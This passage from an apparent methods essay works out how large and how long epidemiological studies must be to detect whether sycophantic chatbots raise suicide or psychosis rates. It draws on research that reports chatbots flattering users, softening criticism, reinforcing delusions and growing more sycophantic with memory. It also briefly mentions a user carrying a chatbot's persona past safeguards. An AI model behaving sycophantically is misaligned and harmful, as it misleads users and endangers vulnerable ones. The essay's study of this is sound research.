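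| Share of users exposed | Events (Schoenfeld) | Person-years (Schoenfeld) | Events (corrected) | Person-years (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,006 | 7.0 million | 704 | 4.9 million |
| 10% | 531 | 3.6 million | 390 | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 299 | 1.9 million | 241 | 1.6 million |
| 50% | 191 | 1.1 million | 199 | 1.1 million |
| 90% | 531 | 2.6 million | 744 | 3.7 million |

The precision of the comparison depends mostly on the group with fewer events. A small exposed group has more events than an equally small unexposed group, because its suicide rate is higher. A company that gives 90% of users the more sycophantic model therefore learns less per person-year than one that gives it to 10%, and it puts far more people at risk. Schoenfeld's formula does not reflect this difference, because it gives the same required number of events whether 10% or 90% of users are exposed.

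Studies that use existing records can have very unequal groups. *Sodium channel-inhibiting drugs and cancer survival*, a plan for a study of British primary-care records, assumed 20 unexposed patients for each exposed one. The study would need 1,344 deaths to detect a ratio of 1.42, compared with 256 if the groups were equal in size.

All of these numbers hold only if the groups are otherwise alike, as random assignment would tend to make them. When people choose their own chatbots, researchers have to adjust for differences such as age, sex and earlier illness, which makes the estimate less precise. A common method gives extra weight to users who are unusual for their group, such as an older man among mostly young women, so that the groups resemble each other. If there are few such users, the result depends heavily on them.

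Yang and colleagues measure how similar the groups are with an overlap coefficient, which is 1 in a randomised trial. In an example with groups of equal size, a randomised trial needed 156 participants, while an observational study with the same aim needed 206 at an overlap of 0.90 and 386 at 0.83. When the groups are equal in size, this proportional increase depends only on the overlap, so it should also apply to rare outcomes. For suicide and a ratio of 1.5, the requirement would rise from 1.1 million person-years to about 1.4 million at an overlap of 0.90 and 2.7 million at 0.83. Mistakes in recording which users had a sycophantic chatbot would raise it further.

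### From person-years to users and months

A million person-years can come from following a million users for a year or four million for three months. Martin's *Incidence Rate Using Person-Time* points out that this equivalence assumes a constant rate. In his example, two deaths among two people followed for 50 years give the same incidence as two deaths among 100 people followed for one year, even though the two situations are very different.

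For a chatbot study, the two arrangements are interchangeable if the underlying suicide rate does not change with the season or with time since a person started using the chatbot, if sycophancy has an immediate and constant effect, and if the additional users resemble the others. Under these conditions, with a ratio of 1.5, either arrangement should yield about 175 suicides.

A large company has enough users to make almost any study short. With 100 million users in each group, the 191 suicides needed for a ratio of 1.5 would occur in about two days. By the formula, the study would have 80% power, but only for an effect that appears within two days. A study of the GPT-4o update of April 2025 has the same problem. Four days of use by 500 million people amounts to 5.5 million person-years, but a delusion that takes weeks of conversation to develop would barely have begun.

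### Effects that take time to appear

Epidemiologists use the term induction time for the interval between an exposure and the start of the disease it causes. It can be very long. Rothman (2002), in *Epidemiology*, gives the example of a vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers had taken the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol while pregnant with them. Nobody knows the induction time for chatbots and suicide or psychosis. Morrin and colleagues describe deterioration over days or weeks, but the 16-year-old in their account had been talking to ChatGPT for months.

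Suppose sycophancy has no effect during a person's first three months of use, and then raises the suicide rate by 50%. The studies below all have a million person-years and groups of equal size, and everyone starts using the chatbot on the first day of the study.

| Users and follow-up | Expected suicides, less sycophantic | Expected suicides, more sycophantic | Overall ratio | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
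| 4 million for 3 months | 70 | 70 | 1.00 | none |
| 2 million for 6 months | 70 | 88 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 1 million for 12 months | 70 | 96 | 1.38 | 54% |
| 500,000 for 24 months | 70 | 101 | 1.44 | 66% |
| Any of these, if the effect began at once | 70 | 105 | 1.50 | 76% |

The effect does not show up at all in the three-month study, and adding users would not change that. With 40 million users, the expected number of suicides would be 700 in each group, and the ratio would be close to 1, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.90 to 1.11. Readers could easily mistake such a precise result for proof that the chatbot was safe.

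*Impact of a non-constant baseline hazard on detection of time-dependent treatment effects* (Jachno, Heritier and Wolfe, 2021) simulated cancer trials in which the treatment took one, three or ten months to start working. The trials were planned to have 80% power over 50 months if there was no delay, and even a one-month delay noticeably reduced that power. With a three-month delay and a constant underlying event rate, 26% of the events came before the treatment began to work, because the patients' cancers progressed quickly. Suicides would accumulate more evenly, with only about 6% falling in the first three months of a 50-month study, so a three-month delay would reduce power less in a long suicide study than in these trials.

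Researchers who expect a delayed effect can leave out the early events. In the one-year study in the table, ignoring the first three months would raise power from 54% to 64%. If the effect had begun at once, ignoring those months would reduce power from 76% to 64%. Jachno and colleagues found the same trade-off, and no test they tried was consistently powerful across all patterns. Researchers should choose their rule before they see the results, so that they can't try several cut-off points and report the one that gives the most striking ratio.

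Users who join late also make an effect harder to detect. If people join evenly throughout a one-year study, only 56% of the person-time comes after a user's third month, compared with 75% if everyone starts on the first day, and the expected ratio falls from 1.38 to 1.28. Ristl, Ballarini and colleagues (2020) likewise note in *Delayed treatment effects, treatment switching and heterogeneous patient populations* that when an effect changes over time, power depends on recruitment and trial length, because both determine when events occur. In one scenario in *Treating non-responders*, no sample size could reach the desired power within the planned duration, because patients who joined late could not be followed for long enough.

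The effect could also be strongest early. If sycophancy mainly harms people who are already close to a crisis, most of the extra deaths might occur in the first weeks, and a long study would dilute the effect by including later months in which the groups didn't differ. Reporting ratios separately for the first month, the next two months and so on would help distinguish the two patterns, but each period would need enough events for its own estimate.

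### Users who leave

To allow for dropout, researchers usually divide the planned sample by the share of participants they expect to remain. If 20% are expected to leave, *Statistical significance and sample size calculations* multiplies the sample by 100/80, or 1.25. This suits a trial that measures everyone once, at the end. But in a study that counts person-time, people who leave halfway through still contribute half of their planned follow-up.

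If 10% of the remaining users leave each month, only 28% are left after a year, so the standard allowance for dropout would multiply the sample by 3.5. But the group would still contribute 57% of the person-time it would have if nobody had left. To obtain 1.09 million person-years, the study would therefore have to start with about 1.9 million users rather than the 3.9 million that the standard allowance gives. If new users replace those who leave at a steady pace, person-time is the average number of users multiplied by the length of the period, as CTSpedia's *Calculating a Person-Time Rate* explains. But most of that total could come from short stays, which would be of little use for studying a delayed effect.

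Usage data alone cannot show why someone left. Among a million users, about 12 would die by suicide in the first month. If 10% of users leave each month, in the company's logs those 12 would look much like the other 100,000 who stopped using the chatbot. Researchers can use record linkage to identify these deaths and to follow people after they stop using the chatbot.

Researchers should keep following people after they stop using the chatbot, because ending follow-up at the last login can create a false effect. Suppose that sycophancy has no effect on suicide but makes distressed users less likely to leave. Suppose also that 80% of the people who die by suicide in the group with the more sycophantic chatbot are still using it when they die, compared with 60% in the other group. A study that counts only suicides among current users would find up to a third more in the first group, although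 the true rates are the same.

### Models that companies replace within months

The exposure could also easily change during a study, because companies replace their models. For example, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model.

Suppose researchers classify users by the model they had at the start and follow them for a year, but the company replaces the more sycophantic model after six months. If the true ratio is 1.5 and the effect stops with the replacement, the ratio over the full year is only 1.25, and the study would need 4.0 million person-years instead of 1.09 million. If the effect also took three months to begin, it would last only three months, the ratio over the full year would be about 1.13, and the study would need 15 million person-years.

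Researchers can avoid this loss by updating each user's exposure whenever the model changes. The same person then contributes some person-time to the old model and some to the new one, a use of incidence rates that Martin mentions. But this method can attribute a delayed effect to the wrong model. A user who becomes suicidal after months of using one model may die a few weeks after the company replaces it, and the death would be counted under the new model.

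Model changes also make it harder to combine users who joined at different times. Martin notes in *Assumptions* that when researchers measure time from each person's entry, the same month of follow-up falls on different calendar dates for different people. In their third month of use, someone who joined in January 2025 could be using GPT-4o, while someone who joined in August could be using GPT-5. Researchers would have to record the date and model version as well as the time since joining.

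The problem is worse for psychosis, because people commonly have symptoms for more than a year before they receive treatment. A study that stopped when the company withdrew a model would miss most of the diagnoses the model had caused. Suppose that six months of exposure raised the number of new cases by half, and that all the extra cases were diagnosed during the following year. Researchers would have to count diagnoses for 18 months, and the extra cases would be mixed with three times as many background cases as in the first six months. The ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1.17, and the study would need 1,322 cases instead of 191. It would have to follow about 3 million people for 18 months, whereas 1.1 million people for six months would have been enough if doctors had diagnosed every case immediately.

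## Measuring how sycophantic each user's chatbot was

The calculations so far assume that researchers know which users had the more sycophantic chatbot. The easiest way to find out is to test each model version and assign its sycophancy score to everyone who used it. This requires no private data, but it misses any variation in sycophancy among users of the same version. Researchers can instead use transcripts to rate the replies each user actually read. But those replies depend partly on what the user wrote, and so perhaps on whether the user was already becoming ill. A company can avoid this problem by randomly assigning users to a more or less sycophantic variant, though it still has to show that the variants differ in sycophancy. All three approaches therefore require a way to measure sycophancy.

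### What the measures capture

Researchers do not agree on what to measure. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, and 94% considered sycophancy a significant problem in current AI systems. Most counted agreement with a user's views and open flattery as sycophantic, but the experts were divided over softened criticism and a reassuring tone. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark of whether models give up their answers when the user objects, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests how far models protect a user's self-image when they give personal advice.

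For psychosis, the most relevant behaviour is probably acceptance of false beliefs. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared delusional conversations with matched conversations that involved only distress. Long runs of emotional validation were associated with weaker safety responses in both groups. The delusional conversations differed in that the model kept accepting the user's premise.

The Social Sycophancy Scale, by Rehani and colleagues, scores agreement separately from flattery. A rater reads a conversation and scores the chatbot from 1 to 5 on eight statements, two or three for each of three components. One statement is that the chatbot questioned the user's assumptions. The scale's internal consistency was 0.83 to 0.86 out of a possible 1, meaning the eight scores tend to rise and fall together. Internal consistency doesn't measure whether two raters would give the same conversation the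 same score.

To validate the scale, Rehani and colleagues used chatbots instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Human raters gave the flattering chatbots an average score of 4.09 and the challenging ones 2.70 in one sample, and 3.94 and 2.92 in another. Three AI models then rated 838 conversations and separated the two kinds of chatbot even more clearly. But each model rated each conversation only once, so the stability of its ratings is unknown, and the researchers did not test how closely the models agreed. Consecutive versions of a commercial chatbot probably differ much less than these two kinds do, and the scale may not be able to tell them apart.

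Human raters often disagree about how sycophantic a reply is. Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which is 0 if raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of successive Gemini versions, five people rated 73 responses. Their average kappa was 0.58 for whether a response was sycophantic, but only 0.21 for its severity on a five-point scale. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators labelled 48 interactions and reached 0.67 on a similar measure. Two of the annotators co-wrote the paper, and the Gemini raters were not independent either, so outside raters might agree less.

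Yes-or-no judgements therefore seem more reliable than severity ratings. Researchers can still get a graded measure by calculating the share of a chatbot's replies that raters judge sycophantic.

### Programming interfaces and consumer apps

Most sycophancy tests send prompts through an API, which connects software directly to a model. Ordinary users chat through an app or website, where the company may add its own instructions, safety filters and memory. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested four models both ways on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

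The researchers used 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. GPT-4o then assessed whether each chatbot reply validated the user, softened its criticism (indirectness) or accepted the user's account of the situation (framing). For a fourth behaviour, moral sycophancy, the researchers presented 1,000 other conflicts from both sides and counted a model as sycophantic if it told both parties they were not at fault. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic results through the programming interface, then in the app.

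| Model | Validation | Indirectness | Framing | Moral sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 96 → 96 | 75 → 92 | 63 → 93 | 20 → 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82 → 93 | 33 → 64 | 45 → 60 | 22 → 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74 → 89 | 39 → 61 | 63 → 59 | 11 → 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89 → 90 | 40 → 46 | 62 → 63 | 82 → 43 |

The chatbots were usually more sycophantic in their apps than through the programming interface, but DeepSeek's rate of moral sycophancy was almost half lower in its app. A researcher who relied on the programming interface would class DeepSeek's users as by far the most exposed to moral sycophancy, even though ChatGPT's rate was slightly higher than DeepSeek's in the apps.

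Researchers cannot correct for the difference between the programming interface and the ChatGPT app by adding a standard amount to every score, because the direction of the difference depends on the model. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 simulated conversations of 20 turns each, in which the user raised delusional, conspiratorial or pseudoscientific ideas. The older GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour (sycophancy, escalation, delusion reinforcement and harmful advice) through the programming interface as in the app. With GPT-5, the difference was smaller and the app showed more.

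A score can also go out of date without any change in the model's name. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with another benchmark's August results, obtained through the same programming interface. In August, negative behaviour was about ten times as common as positive behaviour such as pushback or referral to help, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed.

Even announced model changes are easy to miss. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model in May 2026 while Klem and Peters were collecting data, and they had to select the old model explicitly to finish their study. A cohort study that recorded only that someone "used ChatGPT in May 2026" would treat two models as one. Researchers should also record whether each person used the app, and test the app at regular intervals.

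### Why two users of the same model can have different exposures

Klem and Peters started a new conversation for every prompt, so their scores describe a chatbot that has no information about its user. Real chatbots often have memory. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites evidence that personalisation can change how ChatGPT and Gemini answer identical prompts in real users' sessions.

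In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured how a user's past conversations affect a model's sycophancy. They had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, and condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They then gave several models ten personal conflicts in which the user was at fault, with and without these profiles, and counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest the user had done anything wrong. Adding a profile raised the share of sycophantic replies by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 30%), 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 (from 36%), and 16 points for GPT-4.1 Mini (from 73%). GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

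Two people who use the same chatbot version could have quite different exposure to sycophancy if one has memory on and the other has it off. Researchers would need to record memory settings, and could not assume that memory has the same effect in every model.

A long conversation can make a model more sycophantic even if it contains nothing personal. When Jain and colleagues gave the models unrelated conversations as long as the students' own, sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ye and colleagues describe models that gradually soften a correct assessment under repeated pressure, without clearly reversing it in any single reply. A test based on single questions would miss this.

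Users' wording also affects the replies. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a finding that sycophancy measurements change substantially depending on whether the user asks a question or makes an assertion. The man in the earlier example might get a more cautious reply if he asked whether his colleagues were monitoring him than if he stated that they were. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who went further, asking a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite safeguards and then pasting it into one conversation after another.

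The amount of use matters too. Someone who gets 200 replies a day, 20% of them sycophantic, reads 40 sycophantic replies a day, while someone who gets ten, 60% of them sycophantic, reads six. But using the total number of sycophantic replies as the exposure would bring back reverse causation.

### Rating users' own transcripts

Transcripts automatically reflect memory, wording and the amount of use. Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and used an AI model to label the messages. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the researchers (kappa 0.57) almost as well as the researchers agreed with each other (0.61), so automated labelling of large numbers of messages is feasible.

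Signs of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. Nobody can tell whether that share is unusual without transcripts from unharmed users. If the share were also about 80% for them, it would hardly distinguish between users, and researchers would need a stricter measure, such as the share of messages that endorse a false belief.

Privacy is another obstacle. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude using a system designed to protect privacy, but could examine only one transcript at a time. A study of suicide or psychosis would have to combine each person's conversations over months and then link them to health records.

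Transcript ratings can also make it look as if there is an effect when there is none. Suppose sycophancy is harmless and half of all users are exposed to it, but raters find replies more sycophantic when the user sounds delusional. If they class 60% of the people who later have a psychotic episode as exposed, compared with 50% of everyone else, the apparent rate ratio is (60/50) ÷ (40/50), or 1.5. Raters should not be told who became ill, but the user's messages may still reveal it, and hiding those messages makes it harder to judge whether a reply was excessive.

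For this reason, the model version or the randomly assigned variant is usually a safer measure of exposure than a person's transcripts. Researchers can then use transcripts from a sample of users to measure how much sycophancy differed between the groups.

### The cost of misclassification

Recording the wrong exposure for some users is called misclassification. Suppose half of users truly have a sycophantic chatbot, and that researchers correctly classify 80% of them (the sensitivity) and 80% of the other users (the specificity). Each recorded group then contains 20% of people who belong in the other one. If sycophancy raises the suicide rate from 14 to 21 per 100,000 person-years, the rates in the recorded groups are:

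$$0.8 \times 21 + 0.2 \times 14 = 19.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2 \times 21 + 0.8 \times 14 = 15.4$$

The true ratio of 1.5 therefore appears as 19.6/15.4, or about 1.27. The study would then need to observe about 540 suicides instead of 191, by Schoenfeld's formula. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of accuracy.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Apparent ratio | Suicides needed | Person-years |
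|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.50 | 191 | 1.1 million |
| 95% | 1.44 | 237 | 1.4 million |
| 90% | 1.38 | 302 | 1.7 million |
| 80% | 1.27 | 540 | 3.1 million |
| 70% | 1.17 | 1,220 | 7.0 million |

The loss is greater when few users are exposed. If only 10% have the sycophantic chatbot, 80% accuracy means that only 31% of the people recorded as exposed are, because the unexposed group is so large that the users wrongly recorded as exposed outnumber those correctly recorded as exposed. The measured ratio is 1.14, and the study needs about 2,400 suicides instead of 531.

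Researchers who know the sensitivity and specificity can correct the estimated ratio, but the correction widens the confidence interval, so it does not restore the lost power.

An accuracy of 80% may be optimistic for current automated ratings. Klem and Peters had two people check GPT-4o's judgements on 100 responses. If we take the judgements both people agreed on as correct, GPT-4o's sensitivity was 76% to 82% for the three behaviours it judged, and its specificity was 52% to 71%. If a study misclassified users at those rates and half of its users were exposed, it would need about 720 to 1,540 suicides to detect a true ratio of 1.5.

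These estimates are rough because each sensitivity comes from 50 or fewer sycophantic responses. They also describe errors on single replies. An average over many replies would classify a user or a model version more accurately, as long as GPT-4o made the same kinds of error for every user or version.

### When sycophancy varies only between model versions

If everyone using the same chatbot version has the same exposure to sycophancy, the number of versions could limit what a study can show, even with a billion users and perfect measurement of each version. Versions also differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy, and some of these differences may affect the suicide rate. If a study compares one sycophantic version with one less sycophantic version, adding users makes the comparison of those two products more precise but doesn't show whether other sycophantic versions would have the same effect.

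Trials that assign whole villages or clinics to a treatment have the same problem, because people in the same village tend to have similar outcomes. Statisticians call such groups clusters. In 1999, Richard Hayes and Steve Bennett published a formula for the number of clusters that a comparison of rates requires:

$$c = 1 + (z_{\text{significance}} + z_{\text{power}})^2\,\frac{(\lambda_0 + \lambda_1)/y + k^2(\lambda_0^2 + \lambda_1^2)}{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)^2}$$

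Here $c$ is the number of versions per group, $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$ are the event rates in the less and more sycophantic groups, and $y$ is the number of person-years per version. The coefficient of variation, $k$, is the standard deviation of the true rates among versions in the same group, divided by their average. If $k$ is 0.25 and the average suicide rate is 14 per 100,000, most versions have true rates between about 7 and 21. The formula adds 1 because this variation is hard to estimate from a few versions.

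The first term in the numerator represents chance variation in the number of suicides, and it shrinks as $y$ grows. The second represents real differences between versions and does not depend on the number of users. With unlimited users only the second term remains. For a ratio of 1.5 and a $k$ of 0.25, we can set the lower rate to 1 and the higher rate to 1.5:

$$c = 1 + 7.85 \times \frac{0.25^2 \times (1 + 1.5^2)}{0.5^2} \approx 7.4$$

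The study therefore needs 8 versions per group, or 31 if the ratio is 1.2. The table gives the minimum number of versions per group for other values of $k$, again assuming unlimited users.

| Variation between versions ($k$) | Ratio 2 | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 19 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 31 | 110 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 27 | 121 | 435 |

The smallest numbers in the table are the least trustworthy, because two or three versions give a poor estimate of how much versions vary. Nobody appears to have measured $k$ for chatbots and suicide. Differences in who uses each version, such as the share of men, could make $k$ substantial.

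Adding users per version reduces the number of versions a study needs, but only up to a point. With a ratio of 1.5 and a $k$ of 0.25, a study with 100,000 person-years per version needs 13 versions per group. It needs 8 with either one million or ten million person-years per version.

Sixteen suitable versions would be hard to find. A company that replaced its default model every three months would take four years to produce them. Successive versions often share training data and methods, so they are less independent than the formula assumes. Combining data from several companies would provide more versions sooner, but it would also add differences in users, apps and safeguards, which would probably increase $k$.

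If a study compares only two equally sycophantic versions and $k$ is 0.25, there is about a one-in-four chance that their suicide rates differ by a factor of 1.5 or more. With enough users, such a difference would be highly significant. If the researchers had labelled one of the versions "sycophantic", they could easily blame sycophancy for a difference that another trait caused.

### Whether sycophancy is the cause

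Showing that one chatbot version is more dangerous than another is easier than showing that sycophancy is the reason. If a company randomly assigned users to two versions and found more suicides among users of one, it would have good evidence that this version was more dangerous and good reason to withdraw it. But reducing sycophancy in the next version would lower the suicide rate only if sycophancy had been the cause.

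For example, Kirgis and colleagues found that in the ChatGPT app, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, reinforced delusions less, escalated less and disagreed with users somewhat more. The two models referred users to outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the beginning of a conversation and GPT-5 mostly near the end. If GPT-4o's users had a higher suicide rate, the cause could be sycophancy or the shortage of referrals late in long conversations, when a distressed user might need them most.

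Without random assignment, even the first claim is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations on which Claude users had submitted feedback. Those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions became more common after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released two new models. The researchers do not attribute the rise to the models, because the mix of people submitting feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

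Warmth is especially hard to separate from sycophancy. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that training a model to be warm and empathetic makes it more sycophantic. In Rehani and colleagues' samples, conversations that raters scored higher for sycophancy also tended to score higher for empathy (correlations of 0.32 and 0.24). If warmth protects lonely users while agreement with false beliefs harms others, the two effects could cancel out, and a comparison of chatbot versions might show no difference.

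Statistical adjustment works only if the traits vary separately. If every sycophantic version is also warm and every other version is cold, researchers can't tell which trait matters, however many users they study. With 16 versions, they could perhaps adjust for one or two other traits, but probably not for warmth, memory, safeguards and response length all at once.

A company could instead build variants of a single model that differ in only one respect. This seems technically possible, since Ye and colleagues describe research that increased or reduced agreement and praise independently inside a model. They also describe an experiment that separated validating language from one-sided factual information. Validation mainly made people enjoy the chatbot more, while one-sided information mainly made their attitudes more extreme. The variants would share most of their other features, so $k$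 should be much smaller than among unrelated versions.

A study could test sycophancy and warmth together with four chatbot variants: one with both traits, one with neither, one with only sycophancy and one with only warmth. If users were divided equally among the variants and neither trait changed the effect of the other, every user would contribute to both comparisons, so the study would still need only about 191 suicides to detect a ratio of 1.5 for either trait. But it would need about 764 suicides to detect whether sycophancy is more dangerous in a warm chatbot than in a cold one, even if the ratio for sycophancy were 1.5 times as large in the warm chatbot.

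## Choosing a study design that needs fewer participants

A study needs about 191 suicides to detect a rate ratio of 1.5. Observing that many in two equal groups of ordinary users takes about 1.1 million person-years. Researchers can reduce the work by reading the chat logs of only a small sample of users, comparing people with themselves at different times, recruiting people at higher risk, or studying a change that a company has already made. Each choice introduces its own biases, and almost every design depends on knowing which users died.

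| Design | Suicides needed for a ratio of 1.5 | Data researchers must obtain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised rollout of two variants | 191 | Variant and cause of death for 1.1 million users over a year | It may expose people to harm |
| Cohort with record linkage | About 250 to 470 | Model version, health history and cause of death for 1.4 to 2.7 million users over a year | Users of different chatbots may differ in illness |
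| Nested case-control study | 239 | Chat logs of about 1,200 people, from a cohort of 1.4 million | Families may control the logs of people who died |
| Case-crossover study | 191 among people whose exposure changed | Chat logs of people who died | Illness may change along with chatbot use |
| Natural experiment | About 50 during the change, if researchers know the usual rate exactly | Dates of the change, and deaths among users | Other things change at the same time |

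### Randomised rollouts and linked cohorts

In a randomised rollout, a company randomly assigns users to a more or less sycophantic variant of one model, and researchers later compare suicide rates. Random assignment makes large groups similar in age, sex, loneliness and illness, including illness that no doctor has recorded. Companies are technically able to do this, since OpenAI tried its April 2025 update on a small group of users before launch. But such a test is far too small and short to reveal a difference in suicides.

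In a cohort study, researchers follow people who chose their own chatbots. The main danger is confounding, in which something that affects both the choice of chatbot and the outcome creates a false association. Existing illness is the most worrying example. In *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidal behaviour*, Lagerberg, Fazel and colleagues (2021) followed Swedes who started taking SSRIs, the most common type of antidepressant. In the first month of treatment, the rate of suicidal behaviour (attempts and suicides) was about eight times as high among people who had previously attempted suicide as among people who had not.

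Suppose that people with such a history make up 10% of one chatbot's users and 5% of another's, that their suicide rate is eight times everyone else's, and that neither chatbot affects anyone. The ratio between the two chatbots would be:

$$\frac{0.90 + 0.10 \times 8}{0.95 + 0.05 \times 8} = \frac{1.70}{1.35} \approx 1.26$$

Researchers can adjust for earlier suicide attempts that appear in hospital records, but not for attempts that never led to hospital care or for a very recent crisis.

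Researchers can reduce these problems by imitating a trial. *Effect of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor treatment following diagnosis of depression* followed people from their diagnosis and compared those who began an SSRI within 28 days with those who did not. A chatbot study could likewise start with everyone who opened an account in the same month. This makes the timing comparable, but symptom severity may still affect which chatbot people choose.

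### Reading the chat logs of a small sample

To rate the replies that people read, researchers running a cohort study need the chat logs of more than a million users, almost none of whom will die by suicide. In a nested case-control study, they follow the whole cohort through death records but obtain logs only for the people who died by suicide (the cases) and a few comparison users for each (the controls).

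Suppose a user dies by suicide on 10 March. The researchers randomly choose four controls from the users who were alive and under observation on that date, and rate the chatbot's sycophancy in all five people's conversations up to then. They repeat this for every suicide, then compare how often cases and controls had a sycophantic chatbot. Someone chosen as a control in March may die by suicide in October and become a case too. *Application of the matched nested case-control design* warns that excluding such people from the earlier controls can bias the result.

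Essebag, Platt and colleagues (2005) report in *Comparison of nested case-control and survival analysis methodologies* that using four controls per case is 0.8 times as efficient as using an unlimited number. A study that would need 191 suicides with unlimited controls therefore needs 191/0.8, or about 239, with four per case. In general, $m$ controls per case give an efficiency of about $m/(m+1)$.

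| Controls per case | Suicides needed | People whose logs researchers need | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382 | 764 | 2.2 million |
| 2 | 287 | 861 | 1.6 million |
| 4 | 239 | 1,195 | 1.4 million |
| 10 | 211 | 2,321 | 1.2 million |
| Everyone in the cohort | 191 | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |

To match the statistical power of analyzing the whole cohort, a study with four controls per case needs data on 25% more suicides but about 99.9% fewer chat logs. A fifth control per case increases efficiency by only 4%. Extra controls help more when fewer than 10% of controls used the sycophantic chatbot, which could happen if it were a niche product.

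Choosing controls at random adds chance error. Essebag and colleagues analysed 1,340 heart patients, 53 of whom needed a pacemaker, and estimated a ratio of 2.03 for a higher dose of a heart drug. They then repeated the analysis 100 times with four randomly chosen controls per case. These estimates averaged 2.14 but ranged from 1.27 to 3.59. With 64 controls per case, they ranged from 1.82 to 2.33.

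Sampling controls also cannot make up for a shortage of deaths. *Duty to Warn*, a review of antidepressants and suicidality, describes a study of severely depressed young people who had been in hospital. The study included 263 who had attempted suicide, with 1,241 controls, but only eight who had died by suicide, with 39 controls. Even if half of them had taken antidepressants, eight suicides would give 80% power only to detect a ratio of roughly nine or more.

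*Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, an overview of methods for studying drugs, recommends the nested design for rare outcomes when studying the full cohort would be costly. The design also suits studies of chat logs, mostly because the logs are so private and sampling means fewer of them are read. Sampling would save little when studying the model version, because a company already has that record for every user.

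Getting the logs of people who have died may be the hardest part. If researchers have to ask relatives, those who suspect the chatbot may be more willing to share. Suppose half of all users have a sycophantic chatbot and sycophancy is harmless. If 60% of families agree when the chatbot was sycophantic and 40% agree when it was not, the cases will include three exposed people for every two unexposed. The controls will split evenly, so the apparent odds ratio will be 1.5. Researchers can avoid this bias by asking users for permission when they join the study, before anyone knows who will die.

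### Comparing people with themselves

Researchers can also use each person as their own comparison, so that genes, childhood and lifelong illness cannot differ between the exposed and unexposed periods. *Safety of antidepressants in adults aged under 65* explains that a self-controlled case series includes only people who had the outcome. Researchers compare how often it occurred during exposed and unexposed time. If people had equal exposed and unexposed time and attempted suicide 1.5 times as often while exposed, researchers would need about 191 people who had attempted suicide, though they would still have to find them in a large population.

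Suicide itself is harder to study because death ends a person's exposure and follow-up, so a case-crossover study looks backwards from the death. In *An Association between Initiation of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors and Suicide*, Björkenstam, Möller and colleagues (2013) studied 5,913 suicides in Sweden, including deaths of undetermined intent. They compared the 28 days before each death with the same 28 days a year earlier, which matched the season and the day of the week. About 230 people had started an SSRI only in the later period and about 65 only in the earlier one, a ratio of roughly 3.5.

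The other 95% of deaths contributed nothing to the estimate because exposure was the same in both periods. If chatbot exposure changed as rarely, a study would need about 3,800 suicides to find 191 in which exposure differed between the periods.

The ratio of 3.5 does not show that SSRIs cause suicide, because people often start treatment when they are getting worse. Lagerberg and colleagues found that changing the comparison period can reverse the result. Among 538,577 people who started an SSRI, the rate of suicidal behaviour in the first month of treatment was 4.47 times the rate in a month one year before treatment, but 0.62 times the rate in the month just before treatment.

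Heavy chatbot use may also begin when a person is becoming ill. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González quotes Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, about a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers are a symptom of the mania, and heavy chatbot use could be one too. A self-controlled study would control for differences in lifelong vulnerability, but not for a developing illness that increases chatbot use.

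Model replacements avoid confounding by illness because a company does not time them according to any user's illness, but they don't suit a case-crossover study. If a company moves everyone from version A to version B in August, everyone who dies in September was using B before their death and A a year earlier. Every informative death would count as evidence against B, even if B were harmless. The design works better for exposures that come and go, such as a memory setting, but users choose those settings themselves, so illness could affect when they change them.

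### Recruiting people at higher risk

Enrichment can reduce the number of participants needed far more than any of these methods. Suppose that 1% of users have ten times the average suicide rate, or 140 per 100,000 person-years. They account for 10% of all suicides. If sycophancy triples their risk and affects nobody else, suicides among all users rise by 20%, a ratio of 1.2. Detecting this increase in a study of all users takes 945 suicides and 6.1 million person-years.

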